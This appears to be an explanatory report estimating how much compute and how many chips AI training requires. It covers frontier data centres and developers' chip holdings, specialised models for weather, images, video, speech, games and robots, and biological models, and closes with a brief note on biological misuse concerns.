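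xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 2 as the successor to Colossus. Epoch AI recorded a plan for 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips there, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s. That is 2.75 times as many chips as in the first Colossus, each about 2.5 times as fast, so the increase in computing power again comes about equally from more chips and better chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in the world by November 2026, though the number of chips SpaceX has installed may differ from the plan.

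At the study's rate of growth, the leading machine would have reached about 920,000 H100-equivalents by November 2026. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest sites has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the leading machine would have reached about 1.45 million H100-equivalents, close to the number planned for Colossus 2. At 34% utilisation, a site of the planned size could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in two and a half days and 10²⁷ in 25 days.

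China has no publicly known data centre of comparable size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents if SpaceX has completed its plan for Colossus 2. At 34% utilisation, that would still be enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks, or one the size of DeepSeek-V3's in little more than a day. The gap with the United States therefore affects how many models and experiments Chinese developers can run, and how many customers they can serve, more than whether they can train a capable model.

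### Why a company needs far more chips than its largest run

For most developers, the best public figures are for the company's total chips. Epoch AI estimated how many chips five leading developers were each using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
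| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies don't disclose how many of their chips go to these laboratories. OpenAI's estimate is more certain because the company has published its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power grew faster over those two years, about 17-fold from 103,000 H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

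Anthropic uses far more chips than a single training run needs. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of its 2026 models took, would occupy about 3% of the chips it was using in December 2025, or 7% with the heavier use of reinforcement learning described earlier. At 34% utilisation, all of those chips together could complete about 126 such runs in a year. Each run would cost about $165 million at $2 per H100-hour. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that the company's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

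Research accounts for much of the difference. According to Epoch AI, final runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. Epoch AI's figure for final runs excludes the "derisking runs" that prepare for them.

Experiments use a lot of compute in total because researchers test each promising idea at several model sizes. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. A hundred tests that each use 1% of the final run's compute use as much as the run itself, and a large laboratory has many teams testing ideas at once. A rival that learns which ideas worked can skip most of these tests. Epoch AI points out that the rival could then reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost, which makes the total spent on research a poor measure of what the next developer would need.

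Reinforcement learning needs its own experiments. Developers have to build thousands of tasks, check that the scoring can't be cheated and find settings that keep the model improving. In each trial, the model generates many attempts, most of which teach it little because it always fails the task or already solves it easily.

Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model writes, also takes compute outside the final run. Generating a token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses, and training on it takes about six. If developers keep only one token in ten, producing each kept token takes 20 operations per weight, more than three times the compute needed to train a model of the same size on it. Developers can reuse the data for later models, which spreads this compute across several models.

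Serving customers takes most of the remaining compute, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has around a billion users. If each user's conversations came to 10,000 tokens a day, including what the model reads and writes, and each token passed through 100 billion weights, serving them would take 2×10²⁴ operations a day. At that rate, serving would use as much compute as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run every 50 days. The training run ends after a few months, but the company needs chips to serve customers for as long as it offers the model.

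Some companies also have chips to spare. SpaceX, which owns the largest site, now rents part of its capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. An inspector who counted the chips at one of SpaceX's data centres would learn how large a training run the site could host, but would still need to find out who was using the chips and for what.

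## What models for weather, images, video, speech, games and robots require

Outside general-purpose AI, training a leading model can take anywhere from one chip to several thousand. We measure general-purpose training runs by the number of H100s that would complete them in 90 days. To put other runs on the same scale, we multiply the number of chips by the days they ran and by the chip's peak 16-bit speed relative to an H100's, then divide by 90. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, a little under a third of the H100's. Google's TPU v4 has a peak of 275 trillion. This method assumes that all these chips run at the same fraction of their peak speed, so a result could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

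### Weather

An AI weather model starts from the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at each point of a global grid. It predicts what these values will be six or twelve hours later, then uses that prediction as the next starting point and repeats the process, often until the forecast reaches 15 days ahead. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

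Three landmark weather models each trained on 32 chips. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures tested. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that training took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, equivalent to three H100s for 90 days. Google DeepMind's next model, described in *GenCast* (2023), produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. It was the first AI model to beat ECMWF's ensemble at high resolution. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) reports that this model trained for five days on 32 TPUs, equivalent to less than one H100 for 90 days. Microsoft's Aurora forecasts air pollution as well as weather. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) reports that its pretraining took about two and a half weeks on 32 A100s, equivalent to two H100s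 for 90 days.

Google's WeatherNext 3 became the leading weather model in September 2026. It takes in satellite images directly, issues a new forecast every hour and predicts surface weather on a grid with points about 11 kilometres apart, compared with 28 for GraphCast. It now supplies forecasts to Search, Gemini and Maps, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). Rasp, Babenko and colleagues report in *WeatherNext 3* (2026) that each of the model's two networks took about 6.7 days to train, but they don't say how many chips they used.

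*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes WeatherNext 3's predecessor, which consists of four networks. Training each one took about three days and 490 TPU-days, which implies about 160 TPUs running at a time. Training all four took as much computing as 10 to 20 H100s would do in 90 days, depending on how much of the work ran on the faster of two TPU generations. If WeatherNext 3 also used 160 TPUs per network, its total would be slightly higher, at about 2,200 TPU-days. It may well have used more TPUs, because its networks are larger and Google had to split the calculations for each forecast among several chips.

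Nvidia trained a weather model on a much larger cluster. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) presents a model that rivals the best earlier AI ensembles and produces forecasts 8 to 60 times faster. Choi and Hong list its main training stage as 1,024 H100s for 78 hours, followed by two shorter stages on fewer chips. The run ended within days. Spread over 90 days, it would need 39 H100s, about a thirtieth of the 1,300 that the language model DeepSeek-V3 would need over the same period. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, only twice as many as the weather model, so anyone who counted only the chips might mistake the weather run for a language model's.

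Several newer models need far less compute. Choi and Hong trained their model, Astra (unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), in 56 hours on a single server with eight H200s, and it matches GenCast's overall accuracy. They estimate that it took 9.8% of GenCast's training compute, but their conversion rates each of GenCast's TPUs above an H200. An H200's peak speed is about twice that of the TPU v5p, the faster chip in GenCast's TPU generation. By that measure, Astra took about a quarter of GenCast's compute.

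Coarser forecasts take even less compute. *Otter Weather* (Diaconu, 2026) beat the best physics-based model by 9.6% at 24 hours after less than 3.5 days of training on one A100. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026), an ensemble model, outperformed ECMWF's ensemble on 96% of 570 measures. Its training took 65 hours of A40 time, which is about ten hours on an H100, since the A40 is a slower and cheaper chip. Both models use a grid with 1/36 as many points as GenCast's, so they miss local detail. Even on the coarse grid, the 2025 Google model's error score was 6.3% lower than Sonny-ENS's, but it used more than 100 times the training compute. Extra chips improve forecasts, but a small group can get most of the accuracy without them.

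Published training totals for weather models can be too low, because one forecasting system often contains several networks and the total may count only one. Cheon lists the 2025 Google model at 490 TPU-days, but that figure covers only one of its four networks. The paper on Aurora almost certainly makes a similar mistake with Huawei's Pangu-Weather, giving its training as about seven weeks on 64 GPUs, or about 3,100 chip-days. *One2N* (2026) reports that each of Pangu-Weather's four networks, which cover different forecast intervals, took about 16 days on 192 V100s. That is also about 3,100 chip-days per network, or 12,300 for all four.

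### Images and video

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes it gradually, guided by a written description.

Stable Diffusion made image generation widely available in 2022, because anyone could download the model and run it on a good home computer. Its developers used 256 A100s and reported 150,000 chip-hours, or about 24 days if all the chips ran together. This is equivalent to 22 H100s running for 90 days. Z-Image, which Alibaba released in late 2025, can place legible English and Chinese text in photorealistic pictures and ranked among the best downloadable image models. Alibaba reported 314,000 H800-hours for the full training, equivalent to 145 H100s running for 90 days. That is nearly seven times Stable Diffusion's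 compute, but about a ninth of DeepSeek-V3's.

Some of the best-known image generators are also chatbots. *Compute-intensive models* lists image generation and speech recognition among the tasks of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gives a speculative estimate of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP for the whole model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that compute went into image generation. If GPT-4o counted as an image model, the requirement for the image field would rise from 145 H100s to about 14,500.

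Training a video model takes many more chips. *Movie Gen* (2024) describes a model with 30 billion weights that Meta trained on up to 6,144 H100s, the same number Nvidia used for Nemotron-4 340B, a large language model. Movie Gen generates clips of up to 16 seconds, and people who compared its output with that of OpenAI's Sora and Runway's Gen-3 preferred Movie Gen overall. In the stage of training that used the most compute, each clip came to 73,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

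Movie Gen's total is uncertain because the length of the run is unknown. At 34% utilisation, 6,144 H100s would perform 5.4×10²⁴ operations in 30 days, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, and 1.6×10²⁵ in 90 days. But training used "up to" 6,144 chips, which suggests that some stages used fewer. The developers of the leading commercial video models of 2025, such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, didn't publish chip counts.

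Nvidia has used even more hardware for its Cosmos world models, which learn from video to predict how a scene will change. Developers can use them to train and test robots in simulation. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that training used a cluster of 10,000 H100s for three months. If every chip was busy throughout, that would be 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the estimate for GPT-4. However, Nvidia trained a family of models in that time, so no single one used that much compute.

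*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes the latest version, which combines text, images, video and other kinds of data. It reports training speeds measured on 1,024 GB200s for the smaller model, Nano, and 2,048 for the larger, Super. Utilisation was 23% for Nano and 30% for Super, below the usual assumption of 34%. At the measured speed, the larger cluster performs 1.2×10²³ operations a day, enough to match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in four weeks. These speed tests used image and video data, and a full training run may have used a different number of chips.

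A small team can still build a useful video model, particularly if it starts from an existing image model. ByteDance's *ContentV* (2025) did this with 256 accelerators over four weeks, and the resulting model scored well against other downloadable systems. If those accelerators were about as fast as A100s, the training was equivalent to running 25 H100s for 90 days, not counting the original image model's training.

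### Speech and games

OpenAI's Whisper, a landmark in speech recognition, appeared in 2022. It learned from 680,000 hours of recordings and could transcribe many languages and accents without further training. OpenAI did not say which chips it used, but it gave enough detail for a rough calculation. Training went through about 268 million clips of 30 seconds (some of them more than once), and the network divides each clip into 1,500 short steps. The largest version has 1.55 billion weights. If every weight processed every step, training would take:

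6 × 1.55 billion × 1,500 × 268 million ≈ 3.7×10²¹ FLOP

The true figure is probably lower, because more than half of the weights produce the text, which has far fewer steps than the audio. Even at the higher figure, training would take only 1.4 H100s for 90 days, or about $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. *AI's Never Just One Thing* similarly estimates that training models like Whisper today would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

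Speech recognition has improved since then without a large increase in hardware. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen led a public ranking of English speech recognition when it came out in July 2025. Nvidia trained it on 32 A100s and didn't say for how long, but a whole month would equal only about three H100s for 90 days. This figure excludes the training of Qwen, the Alibaba language model inside the system.

The compute needed to train a game-playing model depends heavily on the training method. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a fast team game with incomplete information, by playing against itself for ten months, and beat the world champions in 2019. OpenAI measured the training compute as 770 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day, so the total is 6.7×10²² FLOP, equivalent to 25 H100s running for 90 days. This excludes the computing used to run the game itself, which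 took more than 100,000 ordinary processor cores at once.

Much of that training went into successive changes to the system. When OpenAI retrained from scratch with the final design, it needed two months and a fifth of the compute, and the new version won 98% of its games against the old one. A competitor who knew the final design from the start could have used five H100s instead of 25.

DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, was the first system to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without learning from human players. Finding a diamond takes a long series of steps, such as making tools and digging underground. The system practises largely inside its own learned model of the game, and it trained in about nine days on one A100. Later that year, Google DeepMind took another approach with SIMA 2, an agent that follows spoken or written instructions in games it has never seen. SIMA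 2 is built on Gemini, so it started with the results of one of the world's largest training programmes.

### Robots and inherited compute

Most leading robot models also start from a model that someone else trained. A robot asked to pick up a cup needs to recognise the cup and understand the request before it can work out how to move its arm. Developers therefore take a model that connects images and language, add a part that produces movements, and train the combined model on recordings of robots at work.

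Nvidia's GR00T N1, from March 2025, controls humanoid robots and can use both hands to move objects. Nvidia reported about 50,000 H100-hours of pretraining, equal to 23 H100s for 90 days. That figure excludes the training of its language component, which came from SmolLM2, a small model from the company Hugging Face. SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which took 1.1×10²³ FLOP, or 43 H100s for 90 days. Including SmolLM2 raises GR00T N1's total from 23 to 66 H100s for 90 days, still without the image component.

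Physical Intelligence's π models have the same structure. The first, π0, started from PaliGemma, a Google model for images and text, and learned to fold laundry from about 10,000 hours of robot data. Its successor, π0.5, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Physical Intelligence has said more about the robot data than about the chips it used. Google's Gemini Robotics models start from Gemini, for which Google publishes no total either.

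This earlier computation is inherited compute, and it can be many times larger than the new training. One2N, a high-resolution weather model, needed only one GPU because it adds detail to the output of an existing model whose weights stay fixed. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports that training the existing model took three weeks on 256 TPUs. That is equivalent to 17 H100s running for 90 days. Canary-Qwen inherited even more compute, since training its 1.7-billion-weight language model on 36 trillion tokens was equivalent to 140 H100s, compared with perhaps three for the speech training.

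A model can build on several earlier stages of training. *AI's Never Just One Thing* traces the stages behind VibeThinker, a small model for mathematics and programming from the Chinese company Weibo. Alibaba's general-purpose base model cost about $410,000 in compute, further training on mathematics added $25,000, and Weibo's final stage cost $7,800. A reported cost of $7,800 would cover Weibo's spending but omit 98% of the compute cost behind the model.

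Whether to include the base model's compute in the total depends on the question. A developer who can download the base model for free needs chips only for the new training. The full total is needed to judge whether a capability could exist without an earlier, larger run. *Compute-intensive models* has separate columns for the base model and the fine-tuning compute, which is the clearest way to record both. Adding up the full totals of many models would count the same base model repeatedly. For example, Hugging Face users have registered nearly 1,000 adaptations of Qwen3 8B alone.

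The number of chips a developer needs also depends on whether it can get the base model. Anyone can download SmolLM2, so developers who build on it don't need the 43 H100s that training it requires. Google doesn't release Gemini's weights, so an outside group that wanted to reproduce SIMA 2 would have to find or train a comparable model first.

### The fields on one scale

Unless noted, the table covers each model's own training and excludes inherited compute. Compute figures use an assumed utilisation of 34%, except those for Whisper, OpenAI Five and Cosmos 3.

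| Model | Hardware and time | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weather** | | | |
| GraphCast (2022) | 32 TPU v4s, 4 weeks | 7×10²¹ | 3 |
| GenCast (2023) | 32 TPUs, 5 days | 2×10²¹ | 0.8 |
| Aurora (2024) | 32 A100s, 2.5 weeks | 5×10²¹ | 2 |
| Google's 2025 model | About 160 TPUs, 3 days, four times | 3–5×10²² | 10–20 |
| FourCastNet 3 (2025) | Mainly 1,024 H100s, 78 hours | 1×10²³ | 39 |
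| Astra, weather model (2026) | 8 H200s, 56 hours | 5×10²⁰ | 0.2 |
| WeatherNext 3 (2026) | Undisclosed number, 6.7 days, twice | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Images** | | | |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | 256 A100s, about 24 days | 6×10²² | 22 |
| Z-Image (2025) | 314,000 H800-hours | 4×10²³ | 145 |
| **Video and world models** | | | |
| Movie Gen (2024) | Up to 6,144 H100s, time unknown | 5×10²⁴ if 30 days | 2,000 if 30 days |
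| Cosmos, whole family (2025) | 10,000 H100s, 3 months | Up to 2.6×10²⁵ | Up to 10,000 |
| ContentV (2025) | 256 accelerators, 4 weeks | 7×10²² | 25 |
| Cosmos 3 Super (2026) | 2,048 GB200s in a speed test | 3.6×10²⁴ if 30 days | 1,400 if 30 days |
| **Speech** | | | |
| Whisper (2022) | Undisclosed | Up to 4×10²¹ | Up to 1.4 |
| Canary-Qwen (2025) | 32 A100s, time unknown | 9×10²¹ if 30 days | 3 if 30 days |
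| **Games** | | | |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Varying number of GPUs, 10 months | 6.7×10²² | 25 |
| DreamerV3, Minecraft (2025) | 1 A100, 9 days | 8×10¹⁹ | 0.03 |
| **Robots** | | | |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | 50,000 H100-hours | 6×10²² | 23, or 66 with its language model |

Outside video and world models, every known total is below 150 H100s. A single server with eight H100s could train GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora or Whisper in about a month or less. FourCastNet 3 would take more than a year on the same server, which is slow but possible for a university group.

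Video is the exception among these fields. Movie Gen took about one and a half times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 if its 6,144 chips ran for 30 days, and the Cosmos programme as a whole may have used more than GPT-4. Both used far less than Grok 4, which took 190,000 H100s for 90 days. ContentV used only about an eightieth of Movie Gen's compute, on the same 30-day assumption, but it built more on previously trained models.

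Developers who publish their chip counts often want to show how few chips they needed. WeatherNext 3, Veo 3 and the newest π models have no published total, so the best systems in several fields may use more hardware than these figures suggest. The gap is unlikely to be large for weather, where Google's previous model needed at most 20 H100s, but it could be very large for commercial video.

The comparison also depends on what counts as specialised. Movie Gen is specialised because it produces only video with sound, though its clips can show almost anything. Cosmos 3 handles more kinds of data and tasks, so it is closer to general-purpose. GR00T N1 has the narrow task of moving a robot, but it relies on a language model trained on a broad range of text. Reclassifying video and robot models as general-purpose because they need many chips would make the claim that specialised models need few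 chips true by definition. When models are classed by what they do, most specialised ones still need few chips, but some need thousands.

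## What biological AI models require

Some well-known biological AI models took less computing than a single H100 could supply in 90 days. The largest used as many chips as DeepSeek-V3, but still far fewer than today's leading general-purpose models. Most of the difference among biological models comes from their training data. Laboratories have measured the structures of only a few hundred thousand proteins, while databases hold billions of protein sequences and trillions of letters of DNA.

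### The main kinds of model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. A structure predictor takes the sequence and predicts the position of each atom. AlphaFold 3 also accepts DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and predicts how they fit together. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 428 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. AlphaFold 3 clearly beat conventional software, even though only the conventional software received information from the solved structures.

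A protein language model learns from amino acid sequences alone. During training, it predicts either hidden amino acids in a sequence or the next one in the chain. The trained model estimates how likely each amino acid is at each position, so researchers can use it to assess mutations or write new sequences. It also converts each protein into a set of numbers that reflects much of the protein's structure and function, which other models can use as input.

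DNA language models do the same with the four letters of the genetic code. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and Nvidia, can take in a million letters at once. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model can estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease without being trained on that task. It can also generate sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome.

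A design tool starts from a goal, such as a protein that should attach to a particular target, and generates candidate molecules. Researchers at the University of Washington built one of the best known, RFdiffusion. The categories overlap, because a good predictor can also help with design. Researchers at Biohub, a non-profit, used its structure predictor ESMFold2 to search for sequences predicted to bind to five proteins involved in cancer and immunity, then made the candidates in the laboratory. Biohub (2026) reports that 36–88% of the compact designs worked, depending on the target, and 15–29% of those based on antibodies.

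### Compute and chips

The University of Washington's RoseTTAFold, a structure predictor from 2021, trained on eight V100s for four weeks. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) estimated that this took at most 3.7×10²⁰ FLOP, and put the cost at about $10,000 in 2023. One H100 at 34% utilisation could do the same computation in about 13 days, which would cost about $600 at $2 an hour.

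That upper limit may be too low, because it implies a peak speed of about 31 trillion FLOP/s for each V100, a quarter of the chip's 16-bit peak. At the full 16-bit peak, the limit would be 1.5×10²¹ FLOP, or 52 days on one H100. A university department could afford either amount of computing.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 64 TPU v3 chips for about 11 days, equivalent to one H100 for 90 days. It trained AlphaFold 3 on 256 A100s for about 20 days, equivalent to 18 H100s for 90 days. AlphaFold 3 still took only about as much compute as the image generator Stable Diffusion.

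Protein language models need more. EvolutionaryScale, which Biohub has since acquired, trained the largest version of ESM3 with about 1.07×10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to 410 H100s for 90 days. ESM3 has 98 billion weights and handles protein structure and function as well as sequences. The company's next family, ESMC, focuses on representing proteins for use by other models. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* gives a training figure of 2.37×10²³ FLOP for the largest ESMC model, which has 6 billion weights. That is equivalent to 91 H100s for 90 days, and is more than twice the 10²³ FLOP reporting threshold that a 2023 US executive order set for biological models.

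Chinese researchers had passed that level earlier with xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates its training compute at 6×10²³ FLOP, equivalent to 230 H100s running for 90 days. The developers used 768 A100s from 18 January to 30 June 2023. If those chips ran the whole time, they averaged about 18% of their peak speed, so a conversion based on the number of chips and the training time, rather than the compute estimate, would give almost twice as many H100s.

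The largest training runs are for DNA models. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters. At six operations per weight per letter, its training required 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to running 850 H100s for 90 days. NVIDIA says the run used 2,048 H100s, which would take five to six weeks at 34% utilisation. DeepSeek-V3 used about 1.5 times as much compute on the same number of H800s.

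EDEN, from the London company Basecamp Research, came close to Evo 2's total training compute in 2026. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 28 billion weights trained on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA, mostly from microbes collected in the wild. Basecamp Research reports that training took 1.95×10²⁴ FLOP on 1,008 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. The company called this comparable to GPT-4, but Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is about 11 times higher.

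Most of the known compute behind ESMFold2, a structure predictor that Biohub released in May 2026, went into training ESMC, the model it builds on. Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf* explains that the developers trained ESMFold2 on top of ESMC and kept ESMC's weights fixed. ESMC is free to download. ESMFold2 also learned partly from structures that AlphaFold had predicted, so it benefits from AlphaFold's training in a way that FLOP totals don't capture.

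| Model | Known hardware and time | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structure predictors** | | | |
| RoseTTAFold (2021) | 8 V100s, 4 weeks | Up to 3.7×10²⁰ | 0.14 |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | 64 TPU v3s, 11 days | 2.5×10²¹ | 1 |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | 256 A100s, 20 days | 4.7×10²² | 18 |
| ESMFold2 (2026) | – | 2.4×10²³ for ESMC, plus its own training | More than 91 |
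| **Protein language models** | | | |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 768 A100s, 5 months | 6×10²³ | 230 |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | – | 1.07×10²⁴ | 410 |
| ESMC, largest version (2024) | – | 2.4×10²³ | 91 |
| **DNA language models** | | | |
| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | 2,048 H100s | 2.2×10²⁴ | 850 |
| EDEN, largest version (2026) | 1,008 Hopper GPUs | 1.95×10²⁴ | 750 |

Training Grok 4 took more than 200 times as much compute as training Evo 2. At $2 per chip-hour, Evo 2's final run would cost about $3.7 million in chip time, which is a lot for an academic laboratory but not for a well-funded institute or company.

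### Growth since 2017, and the typical model

Compute for the largest biological models grew quickly at first. In an early 2024 report on sequence models, Epoch AI found that it had increased eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. Villalobos and Atanasov, who expanded Epoch AI's dataset to more than 360 models in 2025, found that most of this growth came between 2017 and 2021 and that the pace then slowed.

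In a closer analysis, Epoch AI separates protein language models from what it calls specialised models, which predict a particular property such as structure. The leading language models used about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised ones. Epoch AI kept only models that ranked in the top four of their group by compute at release, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. The best-fitting date for a change in growth was May 2021 for language models, whose compute then grew 3.7-fold a year, and May 2022 for specialised models, whose compute then grew 2.2-fold a year.

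These growth rates are rough because only 163 of the 361 models in the dataset had compute estimates, and because the rates depend on how many models count as leaders. With the top ten instead of the top four, compute appears to have grown faster for specialised models (4.3-fold a year) than for language models (2.7-fold). When the analysts repeatedly resampled the data, some samples fitted steady growth better than a slowdown. The slowdown is plausible, but a few new models could change the estimate. The tenfold gap between the two groups is clearer than the slowdown.

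Most biological models are far smaller than any of these leaders. In February 2026, Epoch AI published a survey of models released since September 2024. Its researchers found about 34,000 candidate papers in academic databases. A language model used the titles and abstracts to discard papers that did not describe a relevant new model, and a second round of screening used the full text. Another language model then extracted details such as each model's size, training data and safeguards. The final database contained 1,196 models.

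The researchers checked 72 "notable" models by hand. A model could qualify if it came from a prominent group, appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, had more than 100 citations or attracted wide interest among programmers. Universities produced most of the models in the full database, but companies were much more prominent among the notable ones. The survey's totals also include leading general-purpose language models, because biologists use them. The survey probably misses many models that drug companies keep private.

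Only a small share of entries had a compute estimate, and these ranged from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 at 34% utilisation would complete the smallest training run in about five minutes. About one in five models were built on an existing model, and so benefited from the compute used to train it. The most common base was ESM-2, a protein language model used by 58 others.

### Does more compute make biological models better?

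Some of the best evidence that larger biological models perform better comes from protein language models. Profluent, a company that designs proteins, trained versions of its ProGen3 model at several sizes, up to 46 billion weights, and tested the generated proteins in the laboratory. Larger versions produced workable proteins from a much wider range of families. They also improved more with further training on experimental results. These findings are stronger evidence than better scores at predicting hidden amino acids, because they come from tests of actual proteins.

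ESMC provides further support, but it also shows how much depends on data. Its predecessor, ESM-2, had gained less and less from added size. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, told Latent Space in *ESMFold2* (2026) that the team overcame this by adding billions of metagenomic sequences. These come from sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents, and cover many microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. With the new data, ESMC captured protein structure steadily better as compute increased, up to a model size of 6 billion weights.

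EvolutionaryScale tested how well the internal numbers of its ESMC models revealed which amino acids touch in a folded protein. The test covers only one ability, and the company has an interest in showing that larger models are worth building. The results also show that better training can make up for smaller size. The 600-million-weight version of ESMC came close to the 15-billion-weight version of ESM-2, which is 25 times larger.

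Basecamp Research found that training data had a similar effect on DNA models. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* compares models trained on the company's own collection with models trained on OpenGenome2, the dataset behind Evo 2. In both cases, error fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.058 for the company's data and 0.047 for OpenGenome2. Under a simple power law, a tenfold larger model would reduce error by about 12% with the company's data and 10% with OpenGenome2. These gains are steady but small, and lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a similar improvement on a practical task.

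Developers also disagree about which network design makes the best use of added compute. Arc Institute's *Evo* describes tests on more than 300 DNA models with up to a billion weights. Transformers, the design behind most chatbots, improved less with scale than the hybrid design the institute later used. Basecamp Research found the opposite with models of up to 7 billion weights, and chose a transformer for EDEN. Differences in data and model size might explain the conflicting results. Either way, models trained with the same total FLOP can differ in ability.

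Evo 2's two main versions are a less controlled test, because the larger one had nearly six times as many weights and also trained on almost four times as much DNA, using about 22 times the compute. It was better at recognising harmful deletions in some genes for small RNA molecules, and its scores tracked the stability of human RNA more closely, but these gains could come from the larger model, the additional data or both.

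On other tasks, large general models do worse than smaller ones built for the purpose. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes a November 2025 study in *Nature Communications* that tested general-purpose DNA models on gene expression, meaning how active a gene is. Specialised models were better at predicting it and at finding the mutations that change it. Training the general models further on the task might close the gap.

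Extra compute might not be enough here. A liver cell and a brain cell contain almost the same DNA, but different genes are active in each. A model trained only on DNA has no data on those differences, however many chips its developer uses. Specialised models can learn from measurements of gene activity in particular kinds of cell, which the general model lacks.

Structure prediction is also limited by data. Abramson and colleagues found that some of AlphaFold 3's abilities peaked early in training and then declined, probably because the network had begun to memorise the few relevant examples. They responded by adjusting how often each kind of example appeared and stopping training at a suitable point. Training on more chips would have led to the same problem sooner. In early 2024, Epoch AI counted about 213,000 entries in the main database of experimentally measured structures, which was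 growing 6.5% a year, compared with around 7 billion known protein sequences.

Language models can partly make up for this shortage because they can learn from sequences first and structures afterwards. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests, including predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. Antibodies are difficult for AlphaFold because it relies on comparing related proteins from different species, and antibodies change too fast for these comparisons to be useful. However, ESMFold2 took at least five times as much compute as AlphaFold 3, counting ESMC. It also learned from AlphaFold's predictions, so the extra compute doesn't fully explain its performance.

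In *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, Aharony (2026) describes the effects of scale as modest or inconsistent and notes that larger models do not reliably beat smaller ones in several categories. Epoch AI likewise concludes in its survey that progress depends more on data quality and availability than on compute. That fits most of the evidence, but the results from ProGen3 and ESMC are too strong to dismiss. Extra compute seems to help most where sequences are plentiful and contain information relevant to the task. Where the task depends on scarce laboratory measurements, a developer with better data may do more with fewer chips. Teran gives the example of Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, which attributes large gains in its latest system to private data and methods.

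### Misuse concerns and safeguards

Biological AI models that help researchers develop vaccines and medicines could also help someone cause harm. Moulange and colleagues warn that these models could shorten the work of developing a dangerous agent and could help produce one worse than those already known. In 2023 they knew of no public record of anyone trying to misuse such a model. They expected the risk to come first from capable, well-funded groups, such as state weapons programmes, because making and delivering a biological weapon remains difficult.

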